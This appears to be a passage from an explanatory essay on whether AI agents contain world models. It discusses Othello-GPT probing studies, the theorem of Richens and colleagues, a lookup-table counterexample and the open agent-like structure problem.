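For trained networks, the best-known evidence comes from the board game Othello. As Richens and Everitt describe it, a 2022 study by Li and colleagues trained a GPT model, the kind of network behind chatbots, to predict legal moves. The network contained a representation of the board. When the experimenters changed that representation, the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board, even for positions outside its training data.

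Changing the representation changed the output, which is evidence that the system uses the information it holds. But this is evidence only about a representation of the board's present state, which is less than a world model in the sense of Richens and colleagues because it does not by itself predict what a move will do to the board.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) reaches a less favourable conclusion about an Othello model. Its test, an inductive bias probe, examines how a trained model adapts to many new tasks. If the model had learned the game in terms of board positions, it should also treat new tasks in those terms. The paper instead finds that its Othello model relies on heuristics, or rules of thumb, and cites other work that describes an Othello-trained GPT model's computations as "bags of heuristics".

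The two findings are compatible, because a network can use a representation of the board to predict legal moves without relying on it when it learns something else. But an agent that is supposed to generalise through a world model would have to use the representation in both cases. So the Othello results are evidence that the network uses the representation for one task, but they don't show whether the same information would support other tasks.

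In these experiments, researchers often find a representation by training a second, smaller network, called a probe, to read it from the agent's network. Richens and colleagues object that the model might then be in the agent, in the probe, or in the two together. Changing the representation and watching the output reduces this ambiguity. But they argue that taking consistent changes in behaviour as the criterion for a world model risks circular reasoning, because an agent that responds correctly when its representation is changed must, by the 2024 theorem, already have a causal model.

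### Recoverable but unused

An observer could recover an environment's transition probabilities from the choices of an agent that relies on a lookup table and doesn't use the probabilities itself. An environment with 20 states, 5 actions and 20 possible next states has 2,000 transition probabilities. If the observer offers 50 choices to find each one, a table of 100,000 first actions is enough to answer them all. Someone who knew the probabilities could fill in the table and add simple rules for moving between states.

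The observer could then recover every probability from the table. For the sticky door, the entries would change from "wait" to "push" at k = 15. But no part of the table predicts how the door will behave, and the agent never calculates with the number 0.3. Richens and colleagues accept this limit, saying their theorem proves that a world model is encoded in the policy, "not its specific use (e.g. for planning)".

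The theorem therefore supports their conclusion that there is no "model-free path" to general agents only in the sense that if model-free methods produce a sufficiently general agent, its policy contains the information that a model would. It does not imply that model-free methods fail. In domains where nobody can learn the dynamics, no method can produce such an agent.

A lookup table that covered every goal up to a large depth would be too big for a real network to store, so a compact agent would probably have to store shared information about the world and calculate its answers from it. None of these theorems proves this, because none of them limits the agent's size.

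Researchers in agent foundations call a stronger version of this question the *agent-like structure problem*. Suppose a system reliably steers distant parts of the world into a small set of possible states. The problem is whether, as the system becomes larger or more powerful, the probability approaches 1 that it contains a world model and a search process that uses the model. A positive answer would establish that such systems use their world models to choose actions.

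The word "reliably" excludes some easy counterexamples. A program that waits for a day and then takes over thousands of computers through one known security flaw has a large effect without any model. But it stops working once someone repairs the flaw, whereas a system with a model and a search process might find another way in.

Other counterexamples are harder to exclude. An agent could repeatedly generate rough models of its surroundings, use each one to improve its plan slightly, and then discard it. With enough repetitions, it could reach the same plan as an agent with a permanent model, yet an examiner who searched its memory would find only the plan. It would probably need more computation, so one possible way to exclude such agents is to prove that the most efficient agents keep their model and their search separate, but this remains an open problem.
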